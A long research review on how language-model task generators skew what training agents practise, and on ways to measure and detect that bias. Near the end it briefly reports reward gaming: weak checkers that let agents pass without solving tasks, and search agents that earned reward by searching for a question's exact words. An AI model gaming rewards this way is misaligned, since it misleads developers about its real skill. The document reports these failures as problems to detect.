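Most of a task generator's prompt consists of examples, whose influence is easier to measure because researchers can change them without retraining the model. In *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) showed four models 20 to 80 made-up records of people and varied the share that belonged to a particular group, such as women. The group's share in the records the models generated rose linearly with its share in the examples, and the influence grew with the number of examples.

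The researchers think of the output as a blend of what the model would write without any examples and what the examples contain. For the share of one kind of task, a simplified version of their equation is:

output share ≈ (1 − α) · share without examples + α · share in the examples

α, a number between 0 and 1, is the strength of the examples. Recasens and colleagues use the equation as a way of thinking and don't estimate α, but the equation helps show what happens when a generator's output becomes its next set of examples.

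Suppose a generator would propose ball games 20% of the time without examples, that α is 0.8, and that the tasks surviving each round become the examples for the next. If ball games survive coding and judging as often as other tasks, their share returns to 20% whatever the first examples were. If they survive twice as often, they eventually make up about 70% of proposals and 82% of surviving tasks. With no examples in the prompt, the same filters would leave ball games at 20% of proposals and 33% of surviving tasks, so the 70% would be a very poor estimate of a pretraining prior.

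The models also copied combinations of attributes. When the example records linked women with high incomes, the new records did too, even with equal numbers of men and women. Similarly, if every household task in a generator's archive is simple, the generator might propose only simple household tasks.

Prompts for generating tasks, unlike prompts for filling in records, usually include a request for something new. That request could weaken the copying or even reverse it, so that the generator avoids tasks like those in its prompt. In GenSim, a library full of block tasks led to more block tasks, which suggests that copying can outweigh the request, but nobody has measured how strong the effect is when the prompt calls for originality.

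### Two hundred rounds of OMNI-EPIC

The 200-round run of OMNI-EPIC shows how difficult attribution is in a real system. Faldor and colleagues started it from the usual three seeds (the bridge, the stairs and the ball) and mapped the resulting tasks by similarity. One region of the map contains ball-kicking tasks, which gradually gain moving obstacles and targets. Another contains tasks where the robot pushes or delivers objects to a target, and a third contains navigation over platforms and rough ground. A further cluster contains tasks where the robot fetches an object outdoors, in connected rooms, or on two levels joined by a ramp.

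The moving platforms, buttons and levers that the seeds lacked may not have been the model's own ideas, because its prompts contained similar features elsewhere. Every prompt also included a fixed set of sample programs. In one, the robot presses a button to start a boat that carries it across lava, and in another it pulls a lever to open a door. The instructions mention moving objects as well.

The clusters also have obvious sources in the prompt. Kicking a ball was a seed task, and the bridge and the stairs are both navigation tasks. Delivery by pushing suits a robot that, according to the instructions, can push things but not carry them. Retrieval is more likely to reflect a preference in the model's weights, because none of the seed tasks involves fetching and fetching fits poorly with the rule against carrying. But fetching is also common in video games, which the prompt suggests as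 inspiration, so the model may just have been following the prompt.

Five shorter runs with trained agents started from the same seeds and produced quite different tasks. Faldor and colleagues take this as a sign that the seeds don't heavily influence the system's ability to generate diverse tasks. But since the seeds didn't vary, the differences must have come from something else, such as the random choice of archived tasks. Measuring the seeds' influence would require runs with different seeds.

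When the researchers showed the model randomly chosen archived tasks instead of similar ones, the agents learned 5 tasks, compared with 16 in the main run. The agents learned none when the researchers removed the instruction to keep tasks learnable. But the researchers also added a request for rich environments with many objects, which probably made the tasks harder, so the effect of the removal alone is unclear. They ran each variation once and counted how many tasks the agents learned, not what kinds the model proposed. The results show that prompts and examples greatly affect how many tasks the agents learn, but not which preferences they cause in the model's proposals.

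### An experiment that could separate the causes

Cross-tuning would be a good way to settle the question. Researchers would train two open base models separately on each of two post-training datasets, then give the four resulting models the same task-generation prompt. Because all four can follow instructions, the researchers could use a real generator's prompt, which a base model might continue as if it were part of a document.

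The table gives invented shares of household tasks among the proposals and what each pattern would mean.

| A with X | A with Y | B with X | B with Y | Likely source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28% | 11% | 10% | Base model |
| 30% | 11% | 28% | 10% | Post-training data |
| 30% | 11% | 10% | 28% | The particular combination |
| 10% | 11% | 10% | 11% | Neither, though all four may share a bias |

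The researchers should count every proposal before any code runs, because the filters would otherwise distort the comparison. With 1,000 proposals from each model, the sampling error on a share of 20% would be about 2.5 percentage points either way. Random variation between training runs could easily be larger, so each combination would need several runs. The post-training should also include preference learning and reinforcement learning, which Itzhak and colleagues left out.

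Researchers could measure the effects of the prompt by repeating the whole comparison with different instructions, and with no examples, a balanced set of examples and a lopsided set. This would also show whether the effect of post-training depends on the prompt. Post-training might, for instance, make a model more responsive to a request for chores.

A difference between base models A and B would not prove that text frequency is responsible, because the models would probably also differ in architecture and size. Researchers could test frequency more directly with two copies of one base model. They would continue pretraining one copy on extra text about housework and the other on the same amount of ordinary text, then give both the same post-training. If the first copy didn't propose more household tasks than the second, reporting bias would look like a weaker explanation.

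None of this requires training agents, so a university group could probably afford to do it with small models. The results might not hold for the strongest generators, whose developers don't release base models or training data. With a closed model, outsiders can vary only the instructions and examples and measure how much these matter. Any preference that remains across all the prompts they try could come from pretraining, post-training or both.

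## Which behaviors get too much or too little practice

A generator's bias toward some tasks matters only if it changes what the agent can do. If a robot can learn to do laundry from a handful of tasks, it loses nothing when the generator proposes ball games nine times as often as laundry. Calling a behavior "undertrained" means only that it gets less practice, which may or may not do harm.

### When less practice makes an agent worse

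Answering it requires a comparison with an agent that trained differently. Let S_k(d) be the agent's success rate on behavior k after a fixed training budget spread over tasks according to the mix d. If q is the mix the agent actually practiced and r is the reference distribution, the cost of undertraining is:

C_k = S_k(r) − S_k(q)

A positive C_k means the agent is worse at k than it would have been if the same budget had followed the reference distribution. The budget has to stay the same because extra practice on one behavior takes time from another. C_k will therefore often be positive for some behaviors and negative for others.

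A small training share doesn't always make performance on a skill worse, because skills transfer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot spends 20 hours on drawers and 400 on doors, while the reference distribution would give it 100 and 200. If an hour on doors teaches the robot as much about drawers as half an hour on drawers does, its practice is worth 20 + 200 = 220 hours on drawers, compared with 100 + 100 = 200 under the reference distribution. The robot ends up slightly better at drawers, even though it practices them directly only a fifth as much.

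Other skills need little practice of their own, as with the repetitive Crafter tasks that OMNI's agent learned despite rarely practicing them.

Language-model agents also transfer skills between tasks. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in about 120,000 coding environments, where the agent edits files, runs commands and earns reward when tests pass. Scores also rose on other agent tasks, math and general reasoning. Coding practice clearly helps with these tasks, but it may be a poor substitute for practicing them directly. The developers don't compare the two for the same amount of training.

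Transfer can also be weak or negative. One founder told Barber and Denain that math tasks are easy to create but transfer less well to other abilities. MiMo's developers describe a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes another worse.

### Robots trained on different task lists

The closest thing to a measurement of C_k compares whole lists of tasks, not single behaviors. *RoboGene* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 900 robot tasks from each of four sources, which were people, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the paper's own system. That system also uses GPT-4o, but it counts how often each setting, object and skill has come up and steers the model toward the rarest.

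Without this steering, GPT-4o set nearly 90% of its tasks in homes, kitchens and offices, three of the eight settings on the researchers' list. However, people's tasks used fewer of the 118 listed skills than either model's did, and simple skills such as picking and placing made up more than 40% of the total.

The researchers then trained the same kind of robot controller on demonstrations of 300 tasks from each source. They trained the controllers further on 50 demonstrations of each of five new tasks, such as hanging cups, and tested the robots with changes to the objects, background, lighting or instructions.

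| Source of the tasks | Listed skills used | Success when a person controlled the robot | Trained robot's success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18% | 95% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 75% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 68% | 17.8% |
| RoboGene | 92% | 99% | 40.2% |

The size of the harm depends heavily on which tasks GPT-4o's list is compared with. On the new tasks, the robot scored 3.2 percentage points lower with GPT-4o's list than with people's tasks, and 24.4 points lower than with RoboGene's.

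Impossible tasks can't explain the whole difference, because people's tasks were nearly as feasible as RoboGene's but led to less than half the success. RoboGene also checked its tasks for novelty and difficulty, so variety wasn't the only thing that changed. The robots learned by imitation and were tested on only five tasks. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of tasks can matter a great deal, but it doesn't show which missing behaviors reduced success.

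*Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* (2026) builds tasks for command-line agents by following paths through a graph of related skills. Agents working on these tasks encountered 31% more distinct combinations of situation and skill than on single-skill tasks, and 19% more than on tasks that joined skills at random. Training on the more varied tasks also gave better results and used the data more efficiently.

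### Grading the candidates

The table grades the evidence on how much practice particular behaviors get, using everyday human activity as a loose reference distribution. "Measured" means that someone examined the tasks a generator produced, "inferred" means that the claim follows from a system's rules or from measurements of something similar, and "conjectured" means that the claim is only plausible. The grades don't cover the agents' skills, because nobody has measured C_k for any of these behaviors.

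| Behavior | Likely amount of practice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Handling soft materials | Less | Measured in one 2023 generator |
| Household upkeep | Less | Conjectured |
| Cooperating with others | Less | Inferred |
| Declining an impossible task | Less | Inferred |
| Waiting | Less | Conjectured |
| Recovering from failure | Less in some systems | Inferred |
| Navigation | More | Inferred |
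| Moving rigid objects | More | Measured |
| Short goals with a clear end state | More | Inferred |

**Soft materials.** GenSim produced fewer tasks with rope than with colored blocks. *A Survey on Robotic Manipulation of Deformable Objects* (2023) explains why goals for soft materials are hard to specify. A shirt can be folded in many ways, but designers usually chose one arrangement of the cloth as the goal and couldn't list the others by hand.

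Some simulators still leave out soft materials. *RoboLab* (2026), a set of tests for robot arms, is limited to rigid objects on tabletops and acknowledges that it doesn't fully capture the challenges of cloth, cables and bags. It also needs human judgment to score an open-ended task like "clean up all the laundry". But the gap is closing. *ManiLadder* (2026) includes more than 40 tasks with soft objects, such as straightening a rope and unfolding a shirt, and RoboGen was already training robots on dough in 2024. A current generator with suitable tools might not undertrain these skills.

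**Household upkeep.** GPT-4o proposed very few household tasks as pastimes, yet it set most of its robot tasks in homes, kitchens and offices. Both results can be true, because a task in a kitchen doesn't have to be a chore. For example, a robot can repeatedly move an apple from a bowl to a plate without practicing cleaning. To find out how much practice chores get, someone would have to count them among a generator's proposals.

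**Cooperation.** GPT-4o proposed far fewer multiplayer pastimes than people did, even when another person was present. Many generators, including OMNI-EPIC, also build environments for a single agent, so the agent can't practice with a partner. This may be changing for language-model agents, since Barber and Denain's interviewees reported growing interest in environments where the agent has to deal with a user over several turns.

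An agent that trains only on solvable tasks gets no practice recognizing impossible ones and never earns a reward for reporting that something can't be done. Filters that discard unworkable tasks save computing time but create this gap. LiteCoder-Terminal has such a filter, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees distrusted tasks with a 0% success rate because they might be impossible. The gap doesn't necessarily extend to refusing harmful requests, which developers often train separately, as MiMo's developers did.

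It is harder to tell whether waiting gets enough practice. A judge that favors tasks that are fun to watch would probably reject one about standing still. But a robot on a bridge with rising and falling segments may have to wait for the next segment, so it can practice waiting even if no task is devoted to that skill.

Whether a robot practices recovering from mistakes may depend more on when an attempt ends than on the subject of the task. OMNI-EPIC's bridge program stops as soon as the robot falls, so the robot never practices getting back up. *Environment Curriculum Generation via Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot dog that did learn to recover, on parkour courses generated by a system called Eurekaverse. When the dog missed a jump, it kicked up its hind legs so that its front feet could find a better hold. The prompts never mentioned recovery.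 The researchers suspect that the dog learned it because attempts continued for a while after a mistake.

**Navigation and rigid objects.** OMNI-EPIC's many navigation tasks are weak evidence that the language model prefers navigation, because the seed tasks and simple robot encouraged them. GenSim provides better evidence of a preference for rigid objects, because picking and placing dominated its tasks. However, people also favor picking and placing. The tasks they wrote for the RoboGene study consisted largely of it, and ManiLadder reports that earlier simulation benchmarks did too. Agents would probably get plenty of this practice even if people wrote every task.

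**Short goals.** *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) generated tasks for agents that operate apps through code. Relatively few tasks combined several apps, perhaps because sensible ones were hard for the model to generate, although real users may also need them less often. These tasks became even scarcer when the researchers kept only those that a teacher agent had completed. But single-app tasks aren't always easy, and the generator rated 37% of all its tasks as hard and 29% as easy.

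### How one failure can remove a skill

A failed task can also affect which tasks the generator proposes later. In the OMNI-EPIC run that produced the moving bridge, three platform tasks proposed after the failed box-pushing task involved no pushing.

Faldor and colleagues present this as a strength, because it keeps new tasks learnable and stops the generator from repeating tasks that are too hard. They have a good case, since the agents learned far fewer tasks when the generator couldn't see earlier failures.

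The drawback is that the generator can drop a skill that only needed an easier introduction. In the same run, an agent failed to cross terrain with obstacles, and the generator then proposed a similar course with fewer obstacles. The equivalent for pushing would have been a box on a stationary platform. Three tasks from one run can't show that the failure caused the omission, since the generator might have left out boxes anyway. They also don't show that pushing vanished from the whole run.

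A "failed" label can also become outdated, because it means only that an agent didn't learn the task at that point in the run, after at most one revision. A later agent that had learned to push boxes on solid ground might succeed, but OMNI-EPIC doesn't retry old failures. The generator can therefore keep receiving the task as an example of failure long after it has become learnable.

Several developers of language-model agents interviewed by Barber and Denain want a task to have a success rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. But one suggested including some tasks that the agent can't solve yet, because they become learnable as training continues. The number of attempts also affects which skills the agent gets to practice. If an agent solves a task 1% of the time, it has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts and a 72% chance in 128. A developer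 who required a success within 64 attempts would drop about half of such tasks, even though the agent could learn from them.

### Generated lessons that worked

Failure can also lead to more practice if the generator has a list of skills that the agent must learn. *EnvGen* (Zala, Cho and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 the 22 achievements in the game Crafter, from collecting saplings to making iron tools, and let it change settings such as the terrain and the agent's starting items. GPT-4 designed a set of custom worlds, and the agent trained in both these and the original game. The agent then took a test in the original game, and GPT-4 received the agent's success rate on each achievement. When the agent was poor at collecting coal, for example, GPT-4 designed a world for practicing that.

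The agent trained for four of these cycles, or 960,000 steps in total, half of them in the original game. It then trained for another million steps in that game. Zala and colleagues compared this with other ways of using the first 960,000 steps.

| First 960,000 steps | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| Original game only | 26.4% |
| Worlds ordered from easy to hard | 26.8% |
| Worlds chosen because the agent did badly in them | 26.8% |
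| GPT-4's first worlds, never updated | 29.9% |
| GPT-4's worlds, updated for weak skills | 32.2% |

With a stronger learning method, EnvGen raised the score from 31.8% to 35.3%. Human players score about 50%. The score is a kind of geometric mean over the achievements:

S = exp((1/22) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)) − 1

Here sᵢ is the success rate on achievement i, in percent. The logarithm gives extra weight to progress on rare achievements, so an increase from 1% to 11% counts about 15 times as much as an increase from 80% to 90%. The agent's average reward, which mostly reflects how many achievements it unlocks per game, rose only from 12.1 to 12.6, well within the margin of error. EnvGen therefore helped mainly with achievements the agent would otherwise have rarely reached, such as making stone and iron tools. This is evidence against the view that model-designed practice always neglects difficult skills.

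Eurekaverse is a harder test because GPT-4o, which generated the training courses, was never shown the courses used for the final evaluation. GPT-4o wrote each training course as a program that sets the ground's height and places eight goals for a robot dog to reach in order. In each of five rounds, eight copies of the dog's controller trained on different sets of courses. Eurekaverse tested every copy on all the courses generated so far and usually continued from the best one. GPT-4o then revised that copy's courses, making them harder if the dog reached more than 80% of the goals and easier if it reached fewer than 20%.

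The final test had 20 types of obstacle, including stairs, ramps, stepping stones and a balance beam, each at ten levels of difficulty. Dogs trained with Eurekaverse reached nearly two more goals out of eight than dogs trained on human-designed courses. They did almost as well as an "oracle" trained on the test courses. On real obstacles, the dog jumped gaps of up to 75 centimeters and climbed boxes more than 50 centimeters high.

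Part of the advantage may come from quantity, since the human-designed set had relatively few distinct courses. But training on a set that GPT-4o had made as diverse as possible, without adjusting the courses to the dog's progress, gave worse results.

Eurekaverse's prompt includes an instruction to consider changing or removing any obstacle where the dog gets stuck, which could eliminate a skill, as in the box-pushing case. Testing each copy on all the earlier courses probably limits this loss, because a copy that can no longer climb would lose to one that can.

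In both systems, people chose what the agent should become good at. They gave GPT-4 the full list of achievements in Crafter and told GPT-4o that it was designing parkour courses. The results are strong evidence that a language model can find useful practice for a goal someone has set, but they don't test which goals a model would neglect if it chose the goals itself. Eurekaverse's parkour courses also can't include tunnels, because the program stores only one height for each point on the ground.

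### How agent tasks compare with human work

For language-model agents, the work people do for a living is an obvious reference distribution. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared this work with 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. They used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to categories in O\*NET, a US government database of occupations and work activities. Human annotators checked 90 of the matches and agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

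The benchmarks covered 56.5% of the categories for fields of work and 85.4% of those for skills, but a single example is enough to cover a category. Most of the examples are in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment.

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
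| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Benchmarks also cover skills unevenly. They concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. They barely cover interacting with other people, which is part of most jobs. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues also found that many automatically generated benchmarks contain only simplified fragments of real work, while tasks written by people often combine more fields and skills. This is indirect evidence that agents get too many short goals.

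The researchers attribute the imbalance mainly to convenience, since benchmark designers prefer tasks with clear instructions and results that are easy to check. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, provide a way to test part of this explanation. They had a language model rate 17,951 work tasks from O\*NET on how feasible it would be to build a software training environment for each. Tasks that require a body get zero, which accounts for 43.9% of them. The rest get ratings from 1 to 10 on eight properties, such as how easily a program could check the result, and the average rating becomes a score:

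feasibility = 100 · (average rating − 1) / 9

Computing and mathematics has the highest average, at 56.1, and construction the lowest, at 7.6. Housekeeping cleaners score zero, but only because the index excludes robots. Office and administrative work scores 53.2, almost as high as computing, so feasibility alone doesn't explain why benchmarks contain much less office work than programming. Other influences probably matter too, such as the high value of programming and the fact that programmers design the benchmarks.

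Two other language models produced very similar rankings, with correlations of about 0.97. This makes the ratings look stable, but the models could all be wrong in the same way about what is easy to train.

Neither study measures what agents practice. Benchmarks are tests, and the environments that companies buy for training are mostly secret. One startup employee told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. Interviewees also described rapid growth in office tasks like filing expense reports and updating customer records, so programming may already make up a smaller share of training than of public benchmarks.

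Even a complete list of training tasks would not show how much of the training each kind of task makes up. MiMo's developers report 150,000 web-search tasks, 120,000 coding tasks and 50,000 tasks that involve other software tools. But a long coding task can use far more computing than a short search, and an agent may attempt some tasks many times and others never. In *AgentMercury* (2026), which generates business tasks, only 3,200 of the 43,300 tasks contributed to the agent's training in the published run. The paper reports that this subset still covered much of the variety in the full set.

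Employment is also a debatable target. It measures the number of workers, not the hours they spend on each activity, and a company may want an agent to do work that people rarely do because it is too tedious or expensive. A legal AI assistant trained on tasks in proportion to national employment would also get very little practice with legal work.

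## How to detect the bias

A developer could base the reference distribution on a national employment survey, a list of people's pastimes or a company's plans for its product, and each would imply a different mix of tasks for an agent to practice. Once the developer has chosen one, most ways of testing a generator against it take little compute, because they use only the generator's proposals and don't require training an agent.

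| Test | What it needs | What it gives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share ratios | Labeled proposals and a reference distribution | How far each kind of task is from its reference share | Kinds absent from both lists |
| Stage-by-stage log | Every proposal and the reason for every rejection | The stage where each kind drops out | Ideas the model never wrote down |
| One-factor changes | Two sets of proposals that differ in one setting | What a share depends on | Effects that need two changes at once |
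| Bound on missing tasks | Independent proposals | A ceiling on the share of a kind that never appeared | Tasks the labeler failed to recognize |
| Matched training | Agents trained with equal compute, and independent test tasks | The effect on the agent's skills | Skills absent from the test |
| Corpus tracing | A model with public training data | Training text that resembles a proposal | Whether that text caused the proposal |

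### Comparing shares

The most direct test is a ratio for each kind of task k:

ratio(k) = share of the generator's proposals / share of the reference distribution

A ratio below 1 means the generator proposes that kind of task too rarely relative to the reference, and a ratio above 1 means it does so too often. In the pastime experiment by Lu and colleagues, the version of GPT-4o that received participants' profiles has a ratio of 5/32 ≈ 0.16 for household and relaxation tasks, 24/58 ≈ 0.41 for multiplayer tasks and 11/1 = 11 for music.

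The difference in percentage points is worth reporting alongside the ratio, because the category with the most extreme ratio may not have the largest gap in practice. Music has the most extreme ratio, but GPT-4o's share of music tasks is only 10 percentage points too high, while its share of household tasks is 27 points too low.

Ratios are also unreliable when the reference share is small. One percent of the 575 human tasks is about six tasks, and rounding in the published figure alone means the music ratio could be anywhere from 7 to 23. The household ratio is more precise, with a 95% interval of about 0.11 to 0.23 if the tasks are treated as independent. The true interval is somewhat wider because each person wrote several tasks.

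Changing the reference can reverse the verdict on bias. In the next table, the shares for a home robot and a music-teaching agent are invented, and the ratio appears after each reference share.

| Kind of task | GPT-4o's share | People's pastimes | Home robot | Music-teaching agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household and relaxation | 5% | 32%, ratio 0.16 | 80%, ratio 0.06 | 1%, ratio 5 |
| Multiplayer | 24% | 58%, ratio 0.41 | 10%, ratio 2.4 | 12%, ratio 2 |
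| Music | 11% | 1%, ratio 11 | 1%, ratio 11 | 80%, ratio 0.14 |

A kind of task missing from both the proposals and the reference has no ratio, so the comparison can't reveal the omission. This would happen if neither GPT-4o nor the participants thought of fixing a leaking tap. Categories can also hide gaps. Lu and colleagues' software sorted the pooled tasks into 12 topics, so a kind of task that hardly anyone proposed would have disappeared into a larger topic. A developer can avoid this by listing the kinds of task they care about before looking at any proposals.

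Many papers report a single diversity score, which is a poor substitute for shares. *On the Evaluation of Generative Robotic Simulations* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) scored tasks from GenSim, RoboGen and a third generator, BBSEA, by how much the embeddings of their descriptions differed. With one small embedding model, BBSEA was the most diverse (1.28) and GenSim the least (0.75). With embeddings from Llama 3.2, GenSim was the most diverse (0.34), ahead of BBSEA (0.29) and RoboGen (0.28). A generator's rank can thus depend on the embedding model, and even a stable score wouldn't identify the missing tasks.

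Task descriptions can also vary more than what the agent practices. Chen and colleagues trained a model on recordings of robots performing tasks to predict what a robot would see next. Large errors after little training suggest varied motion. The errors for RoboGen's tasks were low, mainly because every recording of a task began from the same position. It therefore helps to label each task twice, once from its description and once from what the program makes the agent do.

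### Logging what the system discards

Share ratios for the finished tasks show that something is off, but not where it went wrong. To find out, a developer can save every proposal before any code runs, along with the prompt and examples that produced it, each coding attempt and its error, the judge's answer, and the amount of training the task finally received. The training-share formula then splits the gap between two kinds of task, i and j, into three parts:

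q(i)/q(j) = [p(i)/p(j)] · [b(i)/b(j)] · [m(i)/m(j)]

Here is an invented log of 1,000 proposals.

| Stage | Chores | Ball games | Chores relative to ball games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 60 | 300 | 0.2 |
| Code and checker work | 30 (50%) | 240 (80%) | 0.625 |
| Judge accepts | 27 (90%) | 180 (75%) | 1.2 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 0.15, the ratio of accepted chores (27) to accepted ball games (180). The judge accepts chores more readily than ball games, though someone who saw only the accepted tasks might suspect it of favoring ball games. Most of the gap comes from the proposals, so a better prompt would help more than better coding.

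Several papers publish part of such a log. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) started with 1,200 tasks, of which 1,119 passed the first round of checks, 1,106 had a working evaluation environment and 912 passed a final check of the scores. The last step removed 194 tasks, more than twice as many as the other two together. *EnvScaler* (2026) gives reasons as well as counts. It kept 191 of 266 environments, and a language model classified most of the failed tests as type or attribute errors in the code, followed by inconsistent handling of the environment's state. But total losses can't reveal a bias unless they are split by kind of task.

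Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*. They had GPT-5.4 inspect 14,399 command-line environments from a public collection called TMax and assign one of eight verdicts to each, such as "the instructions are ambiguous" or "a file reveals the answer". It found that 35.8% were clean, while 40.4% had a checker so weak that an agent could pass without solving the task. GPT-5.4 then tried each clean task twice, and the researchers dropped those it never solved. They split the results by nine subject categories and eight groups of skills, as a test for bias requires. However, they started from a finished collection, so their counts leave out any environments TMax's developers had already discarded.

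The verdicts are unreliable. Claude Opus 4.8 judged a sample of 120 environments without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts. It agreed on 94 of the 105 that GPT-5.4 had called defective, but on only 6 of the 15 called clean. If a labeling model makes more mistakes on some subjects than on others, the log will show a bias that doesn't exist or hide one that does. People should check a sample of every kind of task, including tasks the model accepted.

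A log usually records only the first reason for rejection. If a rope task's code crashes, the task never reaches the judge, so the log doesn't show whether the judge would have accepted it. Sending the judge the descriptions of some failed tasks would fill this gap with little extra work, though a judge may rate a description differently from a finished program.

Logs can't include tasks that the model ruled out as too hard to program. Their absence would look like a lack of preference for that kind of task, when the cause was the requirement to write tasks as code.

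### Changing one thing at a time

To separate such causes, a developer can generate two sets of proposals that differ in a single setting and compare the shares.

| Change | Example | What a changed share would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Seed tasks | Replace kicking a ball with folding a towel | The examples steer the proposals |
| Object names | Call the ball a "dax" but keep its shape and physics | The word matters, not just what the object can do |
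| Model family | Give the same prompt to another developer's model | The preference depends on the model |
| Simulator | Offer one that can handle cloth | The model avoids what it thinks the simulator can't do |
| Demand for code | Ask for descriptions only | The model avoids tasks that look hard to program |

Molinaro and colleagues used this approach in their potion game. Besides replacing the potions with invented words, they used ten versions of the game that varied the order of the list and the correct recipes. This let them distinguish a preference for a particular potion from a preference for a position in the list. Claude favored the first position, Qwen favored later ones, and GPT-5 showed no position preference. The same check is worth running on a task generator, because it might copy the first example in its prompt more than the others.

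The model-family comparison should use the generator's real prompt and chat template, because the differences Kwon and Zou found with topic-neutral prompts may not carry over.

These experiments need fairly large samples. A developer needs about 200 independent proposals in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that one kind of task has dropped from 20% to 10% of proposals. Detecting a drop from 5% to 3% takes about 1,500 in each condition. Collecting this many is practical when the model writes only descriptions, but much less so when each proposal also needs working code.

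A comparison can easily change two things by accident. Chen and colleagues compared tasks that the developers of task generators had published with new tasks generated by the same released code. They attributed lower scores to the developers having filtered the published tasks, and higher scores to better language models. Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison can't separate them because the filter and the model changed together. Similarly, if a new simulator comes with new documentation and sample programs, its effect is hard to isolate because these also affect what the model proposes.

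Changing one setting at a time also misses interactions between settings. GenSim's library narrowed the proposals most when the filter for repetitive tasks was off, so an experiment that changed the library only while the filter was on would have underestimated the library's effect. Testing all four combinations of two settings avoids this problem but requires twice as many conditions as testing one setting.

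### Limiting what could be missing

Sometimes a kind of task never appears at all. That doesn't prove that the generator can't propose it, but it does limit how common it can be. If the true share is s, the chance of seeing none in n independent proposals is (1 − s)ⁿ. The largest share that would still produce an empty sample at least 5% of the time is therefore:

s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a subject never appears in n independent proposals, its share is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For example, if 300 proposals contain no rope tasks, the share of rope tasks is below about 1%. With 16,000 samples, as in Kwon and Zou's experiment, the upper limit for a subject that never came up would be about 0.02%.

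Whether 1% is low enough to show bias depends on the reference. If rope should make up 5% of the tasks, finding no rope tasks in a sample of 300 means the ratio is below 0.2, which is a serious shortage. If rope should make up 0.5%, an unbiased generator would still produce no rope tasks in 22% of such samples, so finding none is only weak evidence of bias.

The 3/n bound needs two adjustments in practice. If the labeler recognizes only 80% of rope tasks, 300 proposals count as 240, and the bound rises from 1% to 1.25%. And if a developer checks 50 kinds of task, a few of the bounds will probably be wrong. Using about 7/n instead gives 95% confidence that all 50 bounds hold.

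The proposals should also be independent, which is harder to achieve. In a system like OMNI-EPIC, the archive of earlier proposals influences later ones, so one early rope task could lead to ten more, or to none if the agent failed it. As a result, 300 proposals from one run can contain much less information than 300 independent ones.

Suppose a developer runs such a system five times, with 60 proposals per run, and sees no rope tasks. The proposals aren't independent but the runs are, so the same formula applies with n = 5. The developer can conclude only that fewer than 45% of runs would include any rope tasks, which is much weaker than concluding that rope tasks make up less than 1% of proposals.

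Developers can get independent samples by drawing a fresh starting context for each proposal, keeping the results out of the archive, and sampling at a temperature above 0. The resulting bound applies only to that model, prompt and set of starting contexts. It doesn't cover long runs in which the archive has drifted away from those contexts. Developers can study such runs only by repeating them in full.

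### Training matched agents

None of these tests shows that the agent ends up worse. To show that, a developer needs to measure C_k, the difference in skill between an agent trained on the reference mix and one trained on the generator's mix. Both agents should start from the same model and be trained with the same method and amount of compute.

The test tasks should come from a third source, because a test written by the generator or by the people who wrote the reference tasks would favor the agent trained on tasks from the same source. A separate group could write the test before training begins, starting from a list of behaviors, and report a score for each behavior instead of one average.

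Training a third agent on the generator's own tasks, resampled to match the reference shares, would make the result much easier to interpret. If this agent did better than the one trained on the original mix, the mix hurt performance. If it still did worse than the one trained on reference tasks, the generator's tasks were probably worse in some other way, such as having unreliable checkers.

That second possibility is a concern. Yao and colleagues trained agents on fewer than 30% of the TMax environments, chosen for quality, and penalized them for repeating the same actions without learning anything. The average improvement from reinforcement learning was 106% larger than with ordinary TMax training on one outside test and 30% larger on another. If human-written tasks have better checkers than generated ones, someone who simply compares two agents could mistake this advantage for the benefit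 of a better mix.

Yao and colleagues also give a reason why a lopsided mix of training tasks might have only small effects. They argue that reinforcement learning mainly teaches general habits, such as inspecting files before acting and verifying results, while the model already has most of the specific skills. In their data, these habits predicted success on a task fairly well (0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), and individual skills hardly predicted it at all (about 0.55). If they are right, an agent could learn good habits from an unbalanced set of tasks and apply them elsewhere. But these are correlations for command-line agents, and a robot that has never handled cloth presumably needs to learn specific skills too.

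The closest published experiments each leave out part of the matched design. Companies may have run the full version privately.

- The RoboGene study compared people's task lists with models' lists, but it didn't give separate scores for missing behaviors.
- For *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), researchers trained search agents in fictional worlds and compared them with agents trained on real data, using real search questions as the test. Fixed rules wrote the worlds, so the result says nothing about a language model's preferences.
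- *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) compares training in real apps with training in generated copies. The tasks are meant to match, so the experiment tests the copies and not the choice of tasks.

*GUI-GENESIS* rightly kept the roughly 17% of its 1,118 generated environments that failed their own checks, so that both agents would train on comparable sets. Dropping these environments would have removed the tasks that were hardest to copy, along with part of the effect that a test for bias should measure.

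The search-agent results show why separate scores matter. Real data gave better results where memorized knowledge helped, but its advantage shrank on tests built from newer versions of Wikipedia. Training on comparison questions improved performance on real comparison questions. Training on questions with extra constraints made the agents worse, because they could earn reward by searching for the question's exact words. More practice on a neglected kind of task can therefore hurt performance if the practice rewards a shortcut.

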